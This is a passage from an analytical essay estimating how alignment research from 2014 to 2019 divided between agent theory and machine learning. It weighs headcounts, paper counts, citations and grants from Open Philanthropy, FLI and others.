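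The same post also estimates that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and argues that some of their research on current systems would help with alignment whatever their reasons for doing it. Counting only 1% of the lower figure would add 840 people, more than sixteen times the full-time total for 2018, and would put the broad share close to 100%. One commenter on the post thought that alignment needs focused attention, and guessed that the people working on it deliberately still did about 70% of the work by value. The motive test excludes most of these academics from the complaint about wasted research anyway, since few of them were trying to solve alignment.

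### Why a later reconstruction doesn't settle it

The most detailed attempt to fill in the missing years is Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025). It charts the field's growth since 2010 and lists about 70 technical organisations, each with its founding year, research category and number of full-time equivalent staff. The categories seem to provide the split by research area that the older headcounts lack.

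McAleese gives each organisation only one staff number and one category. He estimated the staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and called the result an intuitive guess. This is a sensible way to estimate the size of the field in 2025, but it is less reliable for earlier years because it applies the same number and category to every year since the organisation opened.

| Organisation | McAleese's entry | Estimates for the period |
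|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 30 FTE from 2010, miscellaneous technical research | 3–4 FTE at the end of 2016 |
| OpenAI | 15 FTE from 2016, language-model safety | 0.5–1.5 FTE at the end of 2016, possibly including Google Brain |
| MIRI | 10 FTE from 2000 to 2024, agent foundations | 7 research fellows at the end of 2016; about 14 research staff at the end of 2018; 19 at the end of 2019 |

In these entries, DeepMind and OpenAI have 45 of the three organisations' 55 researchers in 2016, or 82%. But Farquhar, writing weeks after the end of that year, put industry's share at no more than half, even with Google Brain included. Anyone who took the early part of the chart at face value would conclude that agent theory was a small minority pursuit almost from the start.

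The categories are also misleading. OpenAI's safety researchers could not have specialised in large language models in 2016, because Google researchers did not publish the Transformer, the design those models depend on, until 2017. MIRI's label leaves out its 2016 machine-learning agenda and the engineers it hired later. MIRI's entry also stays at 10 researchers throughout, which is too high for 2016 and too low for 2018 and 2019.

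## How many papers were about deep learning?

Papers are easier to sort by method than people are, because a paper records what its authors did, regardless of who employed them. But someone has to read the papers to sort them. The fullest list of papers from this period isn't divided by method, and the lists that can be divided this way are much shorter.

### The fullest list

Riedel and Deibel released the first public version of their database in December 2020. Its core is about 360 items from 2016 to 2020, from 17 organisations with at least a partial focus on safety, including MIRI, FHI, CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI. The core, which they tried to make nearly complete, holds work in traditional formats, such as journal articles, conference papers, books and manuscripts that the authors meant to submit for review. The database also has about 570 other items, including blog posts, older papers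 and research from elsewhere, but its coverage of these is patchy.

For 2019, Riedel and Deibel count 73 technical papers from the 17 organisations and 92 in total, so people outside the organisations wrote 19, about a fifth. The technical category leaves out forecasting and governance, which aren't relevant here. But it combines work on the robustness of neural networks with work on Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle about someone who predicts your choice before you make it. Riedel and Deibel hoped to add finer categories in a later version.

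They name CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors of technical papers. MIRI is not in that group despite the size of its research staff, so agent theory will look smaller in a count of papers than in a count of people. The list isn't enough to determine how many papers were about deep learning, because CHAI, FHI and DeepMind all published work that didn't involve deep networks.

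### A count for 2019

A donor reviewed each year's AI-safety research from 2016 to 2019 to help other donors choose between organisations. These reviews allow a rough division of the papers by topic. In the 2019 review, which also covers December 2018, the donor gave each item a topic tag. Seven of the tags mark technical work: agent foundations, decision theory, AI theory, CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), amplification, RL (reinforcement learning) and ML safety. They cover 25 items, of which 24 are research and one is a workshop report.

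The reviewer chose the tags informally, and they don't correspond directly to the categories of agent theory, other machine-learning work and deep learning. The paper on mesa-optimisers has the agent-foundations tag, although it is about what happens inside trained networks. Vanessa Kosoy's proof about a learner with a helpful adviser has the ML-safety tag, although she trained no models. The placements below therefore follow the same rule as the eight earlier ones and are also judgements.

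Ten of the 24 are agent theory. One is Kosoy's proof, and four are about decision theory, including two critiques of MIRI's proposal that an agent should choose as if its choice determined the answer given by every copy of its reasoning. Two DeepMind papers represent agents as causal influence diagrams, charts whose arrows show what an agent can observe and what it has an incentive to control. Stuart Armstrong set out a plan for combining a person's partial preferences into a utility function. Michael Cohen and colleagues designed a question-answering agent that works inside a sealed box and whose goals don't depend on anything that happens after the box opens. Their agent is a variant of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of intelligence that would need unlimited computing power. Participants in the AI Safety Camp, a ten-day research programme, used small simulations of AIXI to study agents that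 can tamper with their own rewards.

Five papers are other machine-learning work. Alex Turner, who later became a critic of the early field, tried with two colleagues to stop agents from doing irreversible damage. Their agent takes into account a set of randomly generated goals, because irreversible damage will probably make at least one of them harder to achieve. Rohin Shah and colleagues at CHAI had a robot infer people's preferences from the state of the world before it starts work. For example, if a vase in a busy room is still whole, people have probably been walking round it. The other three are about helping a person who is still learning what they like, spotting false rewards by their sudden spikes, and preventing a reinforcement learner from tampering with its reward.

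Another five papers are about deep learning. One is the mesa-optimiser paper, and another tested whether agents trained in a few environments would still avoid lava in new ones. Researchers at DeepMind looked for rare catastrophic failures in a trained agent by first searching its earlier versions, where failures are easier to find and likely to be related to the final agent's. Micah Carroll and colleagues at CHAI found that an agent that had practised only with copies of itself worked less well with people than one that had learned how humans behave, because its copies never made human mistakes. The fifth paper came from the AI Safety Camp and extended earlier experiments on debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. The experiments used images of handwritten digits.

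The last four papers could go under either machine learning heading. Ryan Carey tested quantilisation, which makes a system choose at random among its better options instead of always taking the top-scoring one. Shah and others tried to learn a person's values and biases together in a gridworld. David Krueger and colleagues asked whether a learning system might change the world around it to make its own task easier. The ideas in these three papers also apply to learners other than neural networks, and a neural network is at most one way to test them. The fourth paper, from the San Francisco nonprofit Ought, proposes three projects on iterated amplification but doesn't carry them out.

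| Reviewer's tag | Items | Agent theory | Other ML | Deep learning | Other ML or deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Decision theory | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI theory | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIRL | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Amplification | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RL | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ML safety | 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **24** | **10** | **5** | **5** | **4** |

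The broad share is 14 out of 24, or 58%. The narrow share is between 5 and 9 out of 24, or 21% to 38%, depending on the four unclear items. Classifying the items by their tags alone gives almost the same answer. If agent foundations, decision theory and AI theory count as agent theory, CIRL and RL as other machine-learning work, and the rest as deep learning, the broad share is again 58% and the narrow share is 38%. The match is partly luck, because the tags swap the classifications of the mesa-optimiser paper and Kosoy's proof, and the two changes cancel out.

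Several papers could reasonably be classified differently. Two of the decision-theory papers come from academic philosophers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. One is about how to bargain between moral theories, and the other is about how someone unsure between decision theories should act. Both might well have been written even if nobody worried about AI. Leaving them out raises the broad share to 64% (14 of 22). Keeping the philosophers' papers, someone could also count the mesa-optimiser paper and the one on reward tampering, which also uses causal diagrams, as agent theory. That lowers the broad share to 50%. Counting DeepMind's two diagram papers and Kosoy's proof as machine learning would instead raise it to 71%. Agent theory doesn't exceed half of the sample in any of these versions.

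### What the sample leaves out

The sample is small, with only 24 items, and it is not random. Four of the items are blog or forum posts, so the sample includes at most 20 (22%) of the 92 technical papers that Riedel and Deibel list for the same year.

The gaps also follow a pattern. The reviewer discussed four pieces from OpenAI in 2019, none of them tagged as technical. They covered regulation, how AI might go wrong, the layout of the alignment problem, and the need for social scientists. Yet OpenAI was one of the four largest contributors of technical papers in the database. The reviewer likely left these papers out because the review concentrated on research that would help donors decide where to give, and the reviewer thought individual donors would struggle to add much to the safety work at OpenAI or DeepMind. Since OpenAI built deep networks, leaving out its papers probably makes the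 narrow share too low.

DeepMind was better covered, with four technical papers, but only one is clearly about deep learning. The other three use causal diagrams. Counting by employer would have put all four under deep learning. But four papers are weak evidence of how the whole DeepMind team spent the year.

The reviewer's taste also affected which papers were included. In the 2016 edition, the reviewer tried to judge whether AI researchers with no interest in safety would probably have written a given paper anyway. The reviewer, who had been a summer fellow at MIRI, still considered replaceability in later editions and praised MIRI's mathematics because few others would do it. This standard tends to favor theory, since many people had other reasons to make neural networks reliable. The 2018 and 2019 editions also mention many weak papers that argued, roughly, for letting machine learning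 work out ethics, but the reviewer mostly did not discuss them. Including them would raise the broad share, but they would be little evidence that the period was productive.

### The earlier reviews

None of the earlier editions has topic tags, but the 2017 edition discusses few enough technical papers to sort by hand. Of the 17 papers, nine are about agent theory, three are about deep learning and five are about other machine learning. The broad share (all machine learning) is therefore 47%, and the narrow share (deep learning only) is 18%. Including two DeepMind papers that the edition mentions only in passing raises these to 53% and 26%.

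One of the three deep-learning papers reported an early success for RLHF, and the reviewer said it was possibly the best paper of the year. In another, William Saunders and colleagues at FHI had a human block an agent's dangerous moves in Atari games, then trained a program to recognise impending catastrophes and take over from the human. They concluded that their approach would not scale to harder settings.

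Coverage was also incomplete in 2017. Only a couple of FHI's papers appear because FHI had asked the reviewer to leave it out, and CHAI got a short section because it wasn't looking for money. Most of the missing work from both groups was outside pure theory. The nine theory papers also include three by Cambridge philosophers on the foundations of decision theory, and the reviewer couldn't see a direct link to AI safety in one of them.

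The 2017 review is more useful for checking what MIRI worked on, because it covers MIRI's papers in detail. The reviewer thought MIRI's 2016 turn towards machine learning was a mistake, but found that MIRI had changed direction less than expected and that most of its output was still agent foundations. Five of the six technical MIRI papers in the review are agent theory, which supports this finding. The exception is Ryan Carey's reply to CHAI, in which he argues that a robot uncertain about human values won't necessarily let people switch it off if its model of those values is badly wrong.

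A paper's title can be misleading about whether it concerns deep learning. Andrew Critch's *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* sounds like machine learning, but it proves a theorem about two parties with different beliefs who want to share one AI. If each party judges the deal by its own present beliefs, an efficient agreement makes the AI give increasing weight to whichever party's predictions come true. The paper doesn't train a neural network, and its result would hold for any ideal decision-maker.

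Even a count of five theory papers may overstate how much new theory MIRI produced that year. The reviewer thought that one was mainly a more readable version of *Logical Induction* and that two others added little to MIRI's earlier decision theory. Counting papers gives better explanations the same weight as new results, which inflates theory's share here.

The 2018 edition covers about as much deep learning as agent theory. The reviewer discussed around ten clear cases of deep-learning work, about nine of agent theory, and at least half a dozen of inverse reinforcement learning and other methods that don't need deep networks. Seven of the deep-learning pieces come from OpenAI, DeepMind and CHAI, including iterated amplification, debate and the safety gridworlds. Three are Google Brain's papers and contests on adversarial examples, which would probably fail the motive test. A precise share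 isn't worth calculating, because many of the remaining items are agendas, dialogues or experiments with human volunteers.

Changes in coverage could easily account for the whole apparent surge and decline in deep learning across 2017, 2018 and 2019, so the three years should not be read as a series. Google Brain had its own section in 2018 and none in 2019, and OpenAI's technical work was prominent in one year and absent the next.

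Agent theory's share in the 2017 review depends heavily on what counts as alignment research. The reviewer welcomed about 95 papers on the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but discussed very few of them. If all 95 counted, agent theory's share of the 2017 total would drop from 53% to less than a tenth. The reviewer was wary of giving such work much credit, because making today's systems safer without addressing the larger problems could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. Many of the authors may also have had ordinary engineering reasons for their work, in which case the motive test excludes it.

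### Forum posts and secret results

Theory was more likely than deep learning to appear outside papers. When the reviewer asked MIRI for its main achievements of 2017, MIRI pointed to posts on its own research forum. Several of these posed a problem about how agents playing a game can hold stable models of one another, then solved it with a fixed-point theorem from topology. The reviewer treated forum posts as unfinished work and gave credit only for papers, so 2017 looked like a weak year for MIRI after 2016. Counting the posts might have shown its research speeding up.

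Leaving out posts therefore raises both shares, at least if deep-learning teams posted less of their research informally. The 2019 sample gives a hint of how much. Three of its four posts are about agent theory and one is about deep learning. Removing them raises the broad share from 58% to 65% but barely changes the narrow share.

The effect on the whole field could be larger. Riedel and Deibel report 125 items for 2019 once they include web posts, though they call their selection of posts very haphazard. If that total contains all 92 formal papers, the other 33 items are posts. If 80% of the formal papers were machine-learning work of some kind and all 33 posts were theory, the broad share would fall from 80% to 59%. This is an extreme case, and the 80% is invented. The calculation also counts a post as equal to a paper, although most posts contain less research.

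MIRI's decision to keep most of its results private has the same effect, but nobody outside MIRI can measure it. The reviewer wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" in 2018 apart from a few explanatory pieces. MIRI had 19 research staff by the end of 2019, but it leads only two of the 24 items in that year's sample, and one of those counts as deep learning. Five more papers on agent theory would have made theory the majority of the sample. A team of that size could plausibly have written five papers in a year, so the finding that machine learning was ahead in 2019 applies only to published research. The reviewer also raised the possibility that an organisation that doesn't publish has no results worth publishing.

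Publication delays remove a little more theory from the years before 2020. Riedel and Deibel date a manuscript by the year it first appeared, but change this to the year of publication once a journal or conference publishes it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision-theory paper by Nate Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, was available by 2017 but is listed under 2020, so a count of papers dated 2019 or earlier leaves it out. Philosophy journals are often slower than machine-learning conferences, so this probably affects theory more than deep learning.

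### Papers of different sizes

Counting each paper once has the opposite effect. It gives deep learning less weight than counting authors would, because deep-learning papers tend to have more authors. In the 2019 sample, the ten theory items have 25 authors, or 2.5 each, while the five clear deep-learning papers have 30, or six each. The five items of other machine-learning work have 18 authors, and the four unclear items have 12.

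The 24 items have 85 authors in total, counting people once for each paper they wrote. Counting by author instead of by paper raises the broad share to 71% (60 of 85) and the narrow share to between 35% and 49%. This is a closer measure of how researchers spent their time, but it probably overstates deep learning's share. A long author list can include supervisors who gave advice and engineers who helped for a few weeks, while a theorist working alone may spend most of a year on one proof. The true division of labour for these items probably lies between the two counts.

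### Citations

Counting citations instead of papers would raise the deep-learning share much further. A paper on neural networks can be cited by thousands of researchers who have never thought about alignment, whereas few people outside a small circle had reason to cite work on logical uncertainty. Riedel and Deibel warn that papers on the border of their subject, such as those on interpreting deep networks, have wider audiences and can dominate the citation totals. They think citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper.

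Adding or removing a single paper can greatly change a share weighted by citations, even if alignment researchers' work hasn't changed. A commenter had noticed that one robustness paper was missing from the database. It had four times as many citations as its counterpart there, and would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin. Riedel added it but expected to remove it later.

Papers can also cite work without building on it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* came with free software that other researchers could use to test their own agents. According to the 2018 review, only one of the papers that cited it in the following year used the software.

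## Where did the money go?

In the AI Impacts post that supplied the headcounts for the end of 2016, Sebastian Farquhar put total spending on AI safety at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. In February 2017 he forecast $10.5 million for that year, nearly as much as in the previous three years combined. Any total for the whole period therefore depends far more on what people funded from 2017 onward than in 2014.

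These totals cover more than alignment research. Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from superintelligent machines, so he included strategy, outreach, ethics and training in rational thinking. He thought the Center for Applied Rationality, which offered such training, might account for more than 10% of all spending in 2017. He left out work done for other reasons, even on topics such as verification, much as Riedel and Deibel later did with papers.

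MIRI's accounts show roughly how much of each total went to the main centre for agent theory.

| Year | All AI-safety spending | MIRI | MIRI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | About half | About 50% |
| 2015 | $3.28m | $1.65m | 50% |
| 2016 | $6.56m | $1.75m | 27% |

Farquhar wrote that FHI and MIRI did almost all the work in 2014, about half each. FHI mostly studied strategy, and MIRI's research agenda put little emphasis on deep learning. Nearly all the money for technical research that year therefore went to agent theory, as the critics say. The 2015 figure for MIRI comes from Open Philanthropy, which examined MIRI's finances before making a grant. By 2016 MIRI was spending slightly more, but its share of the total had almost halved because everyone else's spending had grown much more.

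### What a researcher cost

DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain didn't publish what they spent on safety. Farquhar talked to some of their researchers, and to people elsewhere, about how much time they spent on safety work. He assumed that each full-time researcher cost the company $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. He called the results very rough.

He also warned that this method makes industry look bigger than it was. If a lightly funded researcher at a nonprofit moved to OpenAI, their cost in his model could rise about tenfold, even if they did the same work. Suppose ten researchers cost $30,000 each, and one of them moves to a company at a cost of $300,000. Industry would then account for 53% of the spending with only 10% of the researchers.

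MIRI's researchers cost more than that, however. Its 2016 budget comes to $250,000 for each of its seven research fellows, though it also paid for managers, fundraising and outreach. Open Philanthropy calculated that an extra $1.5 million a year would let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers, or $250,000 to $375,000 each. Farquhar's price for industry therefore inflates the deep-learning side only a little compared with MIRI. Industry had 33% to 50% of the researchers at the four organisations he counted and, at his prices, 38% to 55% of the money.

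The high cost of industry researchers matters more in comparisons with universities. In 2017, Open Philanthropy agreed to support Percy Liang, a machine-learning professor at Stanford, and three graduate students with about $320,000 to $350,000 a year, which is about the cost of one industry researcher in Farquhar's model. The comparison is a little unfair because the university presumably paid much of Liang's salary, but it suggests that counting money can give a DeepMind researcher several times the weight of an academic. Much academic alignment work was also machine learning, often without deep networks, so the high cost of industry staff inflates the narrow share more than the broad share.

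### The Future of Life Institute's grants

Most of the new academic money in 2016 came from FLI. Elon Musk had given it $10 million for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial, and almost 300 teams applied. *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced awards of about $7 million over three years to 37 teams in computer science, law, policy, economics and other fields. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of this, enough to fund every proposal the review panel had ranked among the strongest.

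The largest award was about $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). It probably went to SAIRC, a strategy centre that Farquhar counted under FHI even though its money came through FLI. The other 36 projects then averaged about $153,000 for up to three years of work. Over the full three years, that is about $50,000 a year, a sixth of the assumed cost of one industry researcher.

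The projects Engadget described varied widely. One team wanted to teach machines to infer people's preferences from their body language, which fits best under other machine-learning work. Another planned a system that could explain its decisions, which may or may not involve deep networks. A third wanted to keep robots and weapons under human control, which is at least partly a policy question. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley received about $340,000 from FLI, and its research on inferring what people want also belongs mostly under other machine-learning work. These cases suggest that FLI's technical money raised the broad share more than the narrow one, but they are too few to support a percentage.

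A rough lower limit for MIRI's share of technical spending in 2016 is 30%. Farquhar assumed that FLI's grantees spent none of their money in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. Excluding the largest award, that puts their 2016 spending at about $2 million. The safety staff that industry had at the end of 2016 would have cost between $1.05 million and $2.1 million for a full year. If all the FLI projects were technical, MIRI's $1.75 million was 30% to 36% of the total for these groups. The real share was probably higher, because some of the FLI projects were about law or economics and most of DeepMind's safety researchers arrived only at the end of the year.

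### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016 and soon became the field's largest donor. (According to Longterm Wiki, it now calls itself Coefficient Giving.) Because it published the size and purpose of each grant, its grants are easier to sort than company budgets. But a grant usually funds research that the recipient hasn't yet planned in detail, so the classifications below rely on the recipient's methods and stated plans. They are therefore less reliable than classifications of finished papers.

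Its MIRI grants count as agent theory. This overstates theory's share, because the 2016 grant also supported MIRI's machine-learning agenda and the later ones paid for engineers, internships and workshops.

Open Philanthropy (2016) gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI. The centre's possible topics included inferring values from text and video, handling goals that contain vague terms such as "health", and allowing for human inconsistency. Another possible topic, the properties of ideal value systems, is closer to theory. The grant's best single category is "other machine-learning work", as it is for a further $200,000 that Open Philanthropy gave in 2019 for CHAI's students and postdoctoral researchers.

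CHAI also got help from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports university research groups. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017) records $403,890 for this. Open Philanthropy added $705,000 in 2019, partly to pay machine-learning researchers BERI had hired.

The university grant most clearly for deep learning went to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA), where Yoshua Bengio ran one of the world's leading deep-learning groups. Over four years, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave $1.6 million to Bengio and his co-investigators and $800,000 to two professors at McGill University. Bengio could choose which safety projects to pursue. Some of Open Philanthropy's advisers had reservations about his first proposals, and the funder said it would probably not renew the grant if he spent half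 or more of the money on directions it did not find promising.

The remaining grants were for machine learning broadly, and may or may not have involved deep networks. They include the Stanford grant and two to Ought for its work on amplification. Open Philanthropy gave Ought $525,000 in 2018 and another $1 million in 2019. It also began funding PhD students through its AI Fellowship in 2018, and supported Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, in 2019.

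| Recipient | Awards | Total | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $0.50m (2016), $3.75m (2017), $2.65m (2019) | $6.90m | Agent theory |
| CHAI, including grants through BERI | $5.56m (2016), $0.40m (2017), $0.91m (2019) | $6.86m | Other ML |
| MILA | $2.40m (2017) | $2.40m | Deep learning |
| AI Fellowship | $1.25m (2018), $2.33m (2019) | $3.57m | Other ML or deep |
| Ought | $0.53m (2018), $1.00m (2019) | $1.53m | Other ML or deep |
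| Liang's group at Stanford | $1.34m (2017) | $1.34m | Other ML or deep |
| Steinhardt's group at Berkeley | $1.11m (2019) | $1.11m | Other ML or deep |
| **Total without OpenAI** | | **$23.71m** | |
| OpenAI | $30.00m (2017) | $30.00m | Deep learning, in part |

Without the OpenAI grant, the broad share is 71%. The narrow share is between 10% and 42%, depending on how much of the money in the mixed category went to deep networks. MIRI and CHAI received almost the same amount.

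The list is incomplete. It leaves out a BERI grant from January 2019, for example, and Open Philanthropy planned to support a number of leading AI researchers the way it supported Liang. Most of the missing grants are probably for machine learning, since Farquhar described MIRI as the only nonprofit doing technical research at the end of 2016. If so, agent theory's actual share is slightly below 29%.

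The table also leaves out $150,000 that MIRI received to help programmers change careers, because it didn't pay for research. It also omits Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), a grant of $1,995,425, because FHI did so much strategy and philosophy that general support for it isn't clearly technical. Even if that whole grant went to agent theory, the broad share would fall only to 65%. Adding the roughly $5.5 million from FLI's smaller projects would put the broad share between 58%, if they were all agent theory, and 76%, if they were all machine learning.

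Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant of the period was for policy research. The grant provided $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. That is more than all the grants in the table combined, including the one to OpenAI. Including strategy work in total AI-safety funding would make agent theory's share much lower.

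### The OpenAI grant

Whether to count the OpenAI grant affects the result more than any other choice. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. At $10 million a year, the grant was almost as large as Farquhar's forecast for the entire field in 2017, which he had published a month earlier.

OpenAI initially approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything, and a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director. He and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research where there was promising work.

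Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It found planning ten or more years ahead difficult, and thought a close relationship with a leading laboratory would help it respond to whatever happened. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Dario Amodei's sister and lived in the same house as Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters.

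The grant belongs at least partly under strategy work, based on its stated purpose. It also paid for AI research unrelated to alignment. Open Philanthropy wrote that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art, so if OpenAI spent the grant like the rest of its budget, less than half went to safety.

Let f be the fraction of the grant that paid for deep-learning alignment work. In millions of dollars,

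narrow share = (D + 30f) / (23.71 + 30f),

where D is between 2.40 and 9.94, depending on the grants in the mixed category. The broad share replaces D with 16.81, the total for all the machine-learning grants.

| Part of the OpenAI grant counted | Narrow share | Broad share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10–42% | 71% |
| 10% | 20–48% | 74% |
| 25% | 32–56% | 78% |
| 50% | 45–64% | 82% |
| All | 60–74% | 87% |

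Deep learning received a clear majority of the money if the whole grant is counted, but a minority if the grant is left out. The share for machine learning as a whole changes much less, because most of the other money had already gone to machine learning of some kind.

Headcounts suggest the right fraction is well below one. At $300,000 each, $10 million a year would pay for 33 researchers, almost as many as the 37 that Sören Mindermann counted in the whole field outside MIRI in 2018. If OpenAI had an average of ten safety researchers over the three years, they would have cost $3 million a year, or 30% of the grant. That would put the narrow share between 35% and 58%. Even this assumes the grant paid for the whole team, but OpenAI had significant other income, and some of those researchers would probably have worked there without the grant.

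### When the recipients spent it

Counting each grant in the year it was awarded produces large swings in funding shares that have little to do with research. Excluding money awarded to OpenAI, MIRI received 8% of the total in 2016, 48% in 2017, nothing in 2018 and 33% in 2019. MIRI kept working in 2018, funded partly by a three-year grant from October 2017, while CHAI was funded by a five-year grant from August 2016.

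A better method is to spread each grant evenly over its term and count only the months before 2020. The table uses this method for the grants with a known starting month and length.

| Grant | Term | Part spent before 2020 | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI (2016) | 1 year | 100% | $0.50m |
| MIRI (2017) | 3 years | 75% | $2.81m |
| MIRI (2019) | 2 years | 46% | $1.22m |
| CHAI (2016) | 5 years | 68% | $3.80m |
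| MILA (2017) | 4 years | 63% | $1.50m |
| Stanford (2017) | 4 years | 63% | $0.84m |
| OpenAI (2017) | 3 years | 94% | $28.33m |

About a third of the money from the six grants other than OpenAI's was for 2020 or later. Leaving that money out reduces agent theory and machine learning by about the same proportion, so MIRI's share of the six is 43% either way. The OpenAI grant's share of all seven rises from 65% of the money awarded to 73% of the money spent before 2020, because it ran for only three years.

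The 2019 awards to Ought, the PhD students and Steinhardt's group don't appear here, and their recipients probably spent most of the money after the period ended. One check is to remove every award made in 2019, including MIRI's. Excluding OpenAI, this raises the broad share from 71% to 73% and puts the narrow share between 15% and 35%. The timing of awards therefore has very little effect on the total, though it changes the yearly figures a good deal.

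### Why MIRI got less than it could have used

In 2016, Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap. It instead gave $500,000 for one year and published its reasons at length. That explanation is the most thorough outside assessment of agent theory from the period, and it shows that the main complaint about the work predates ChatGPT.

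MIRI chose five of its best recent results for the review. Four were about logical uncertainty and one was about a system that reasons about its own proofs. Four technical advisers, seven computer-science professors and a graduate student read the papers. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Then the staff and advisers met for a day to discuss what they thought.

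They concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one praised the paper on self-reference as one that few computer scientists could have written. Overall, the advisers thought the five results were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

Open Philanthropy also tentatively doubted that the agenda would reduce risk much even if it succeeded. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years. Some still thought that versions of the research could have significant value.

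This verdict calls for caution. The four advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Chris Olah, who all co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which offered an alternative to MIRI's approach. The outside academics helped judge MIRI's progress but not the relevance of its agenda, so the more damaging conclusion came from people with a competing view of the field. But of the four, Christiano had thought about these problems longest and was the most optimistic about MIRI. MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not MIRI had made real progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. None of the outside academics reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, because it was not yet written up.

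Open Philanthropy had several reasons for giving MIRI anything. It recognised that it might be wrong about the research, and MIRI was less likely than most groups to get money from traditional sources. It thought MIRI would bring more technical people into the field and that its new machine-learning agenda might turn out better. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work explaining the alignment problem and to compensate its staff for their time on the review. Because much of the $500,000 was for other things MIRI had done or might do, the amount doesn't show how much Open Philanthropy valued agent theory.

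Within about a year, Open Philanthropy became more generous and gave MIRI a new grant worth $1.25 million a year, five-sixths of the amount it had declined to give in 2016. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but it now saw a stronger case that the work had some chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants to other groups by then, so a large grant to MIRI no longer looked like such a strong endorsement.

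According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), another grant in February 2019 supplemented the 2017 grant, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Together the two grants provided about $2.6 million a year. Support for agent theory was therefore growing late in the decade, although its share of the field's money was much lower than in 2014.

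### Money from other donors

Open Philanthropy's grants were only part of MIRI's income. MIRI took in $1.6 million in 2015, before the first grant, and expected $1.6 million to $2 million from other donors in 2016. When MIRI (2016) announced Open Philanthropy's $500,000 grant, it described it as its largest grant but only its second-largest single contribution. Blake Borgeson had just given $300,000. Timelines Wiki notes that several people who had made money from cryptocurrency gave to MIRI in 2017. By then, Open Philanthropy was aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

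If other donors matched Open Philanthropy's $6.90 million over the whole period, the agent-theory total would double to $13.8 million, and the broad share, excluding OpenAI, would fall from 71% to 55%. The share could be even lower, because Open Philanthropy provided at most about a quarter of MIRI's income in 2016.

But machine-learning groups had other money. Russell received about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, and about $280,000 from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, though some of this money may have paid for work unrelated to alignment. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded a grants programme at BERI, which could have supported either machine-learning or agent-theory work.

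The largest omission is DeepMind, which paid its own safety researchers and so isn't in the grants table. If its team had stayed at three or four people from 2017 to 2019, it would have cost $2.7 million to $3.6 million at Farquhar's cost per researcher, more than the MILA grant. Adding the midpoint of that range to the version with MIRI's total doubled brings the broad share back to 59%, before counting any safety spending by OpenAI or Google Brain.

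## What was the overall share, and how did it change from 2014 to 2019?

In 2014 nearly all technical alignment work was agent theory. By 2018 most of it was probably machine learning of some kind, though deep learning alone may never have reached half. The evidence is patchy because nobody counted people, papers and money for the same year by the same rules.

| Year | People | Papers | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
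| 2014 | | | Narrow and broad near 0% (fair) |
| 2015 | | | Narrow and broad 0–33% (weak) |
| 2016 | Narrow 33–50%, broad 33–75% (fair) | | Narrow 9–36%, broad 42–70% (weak) |
| 2017 | | Narrow 18–26%, broad 47–53% (weak) | Broad at most 80% (weak) |
| 2018 | Narrow at most 57%, broad at most 74% (fair) | Narrow under half, broad over half (weak) | |
| 2019 | | Narrow 21–49%, broad 50–71% (weak) | |
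| 2014–2019 | | | Narrow 15–49%, broad 55–64% (weak) |

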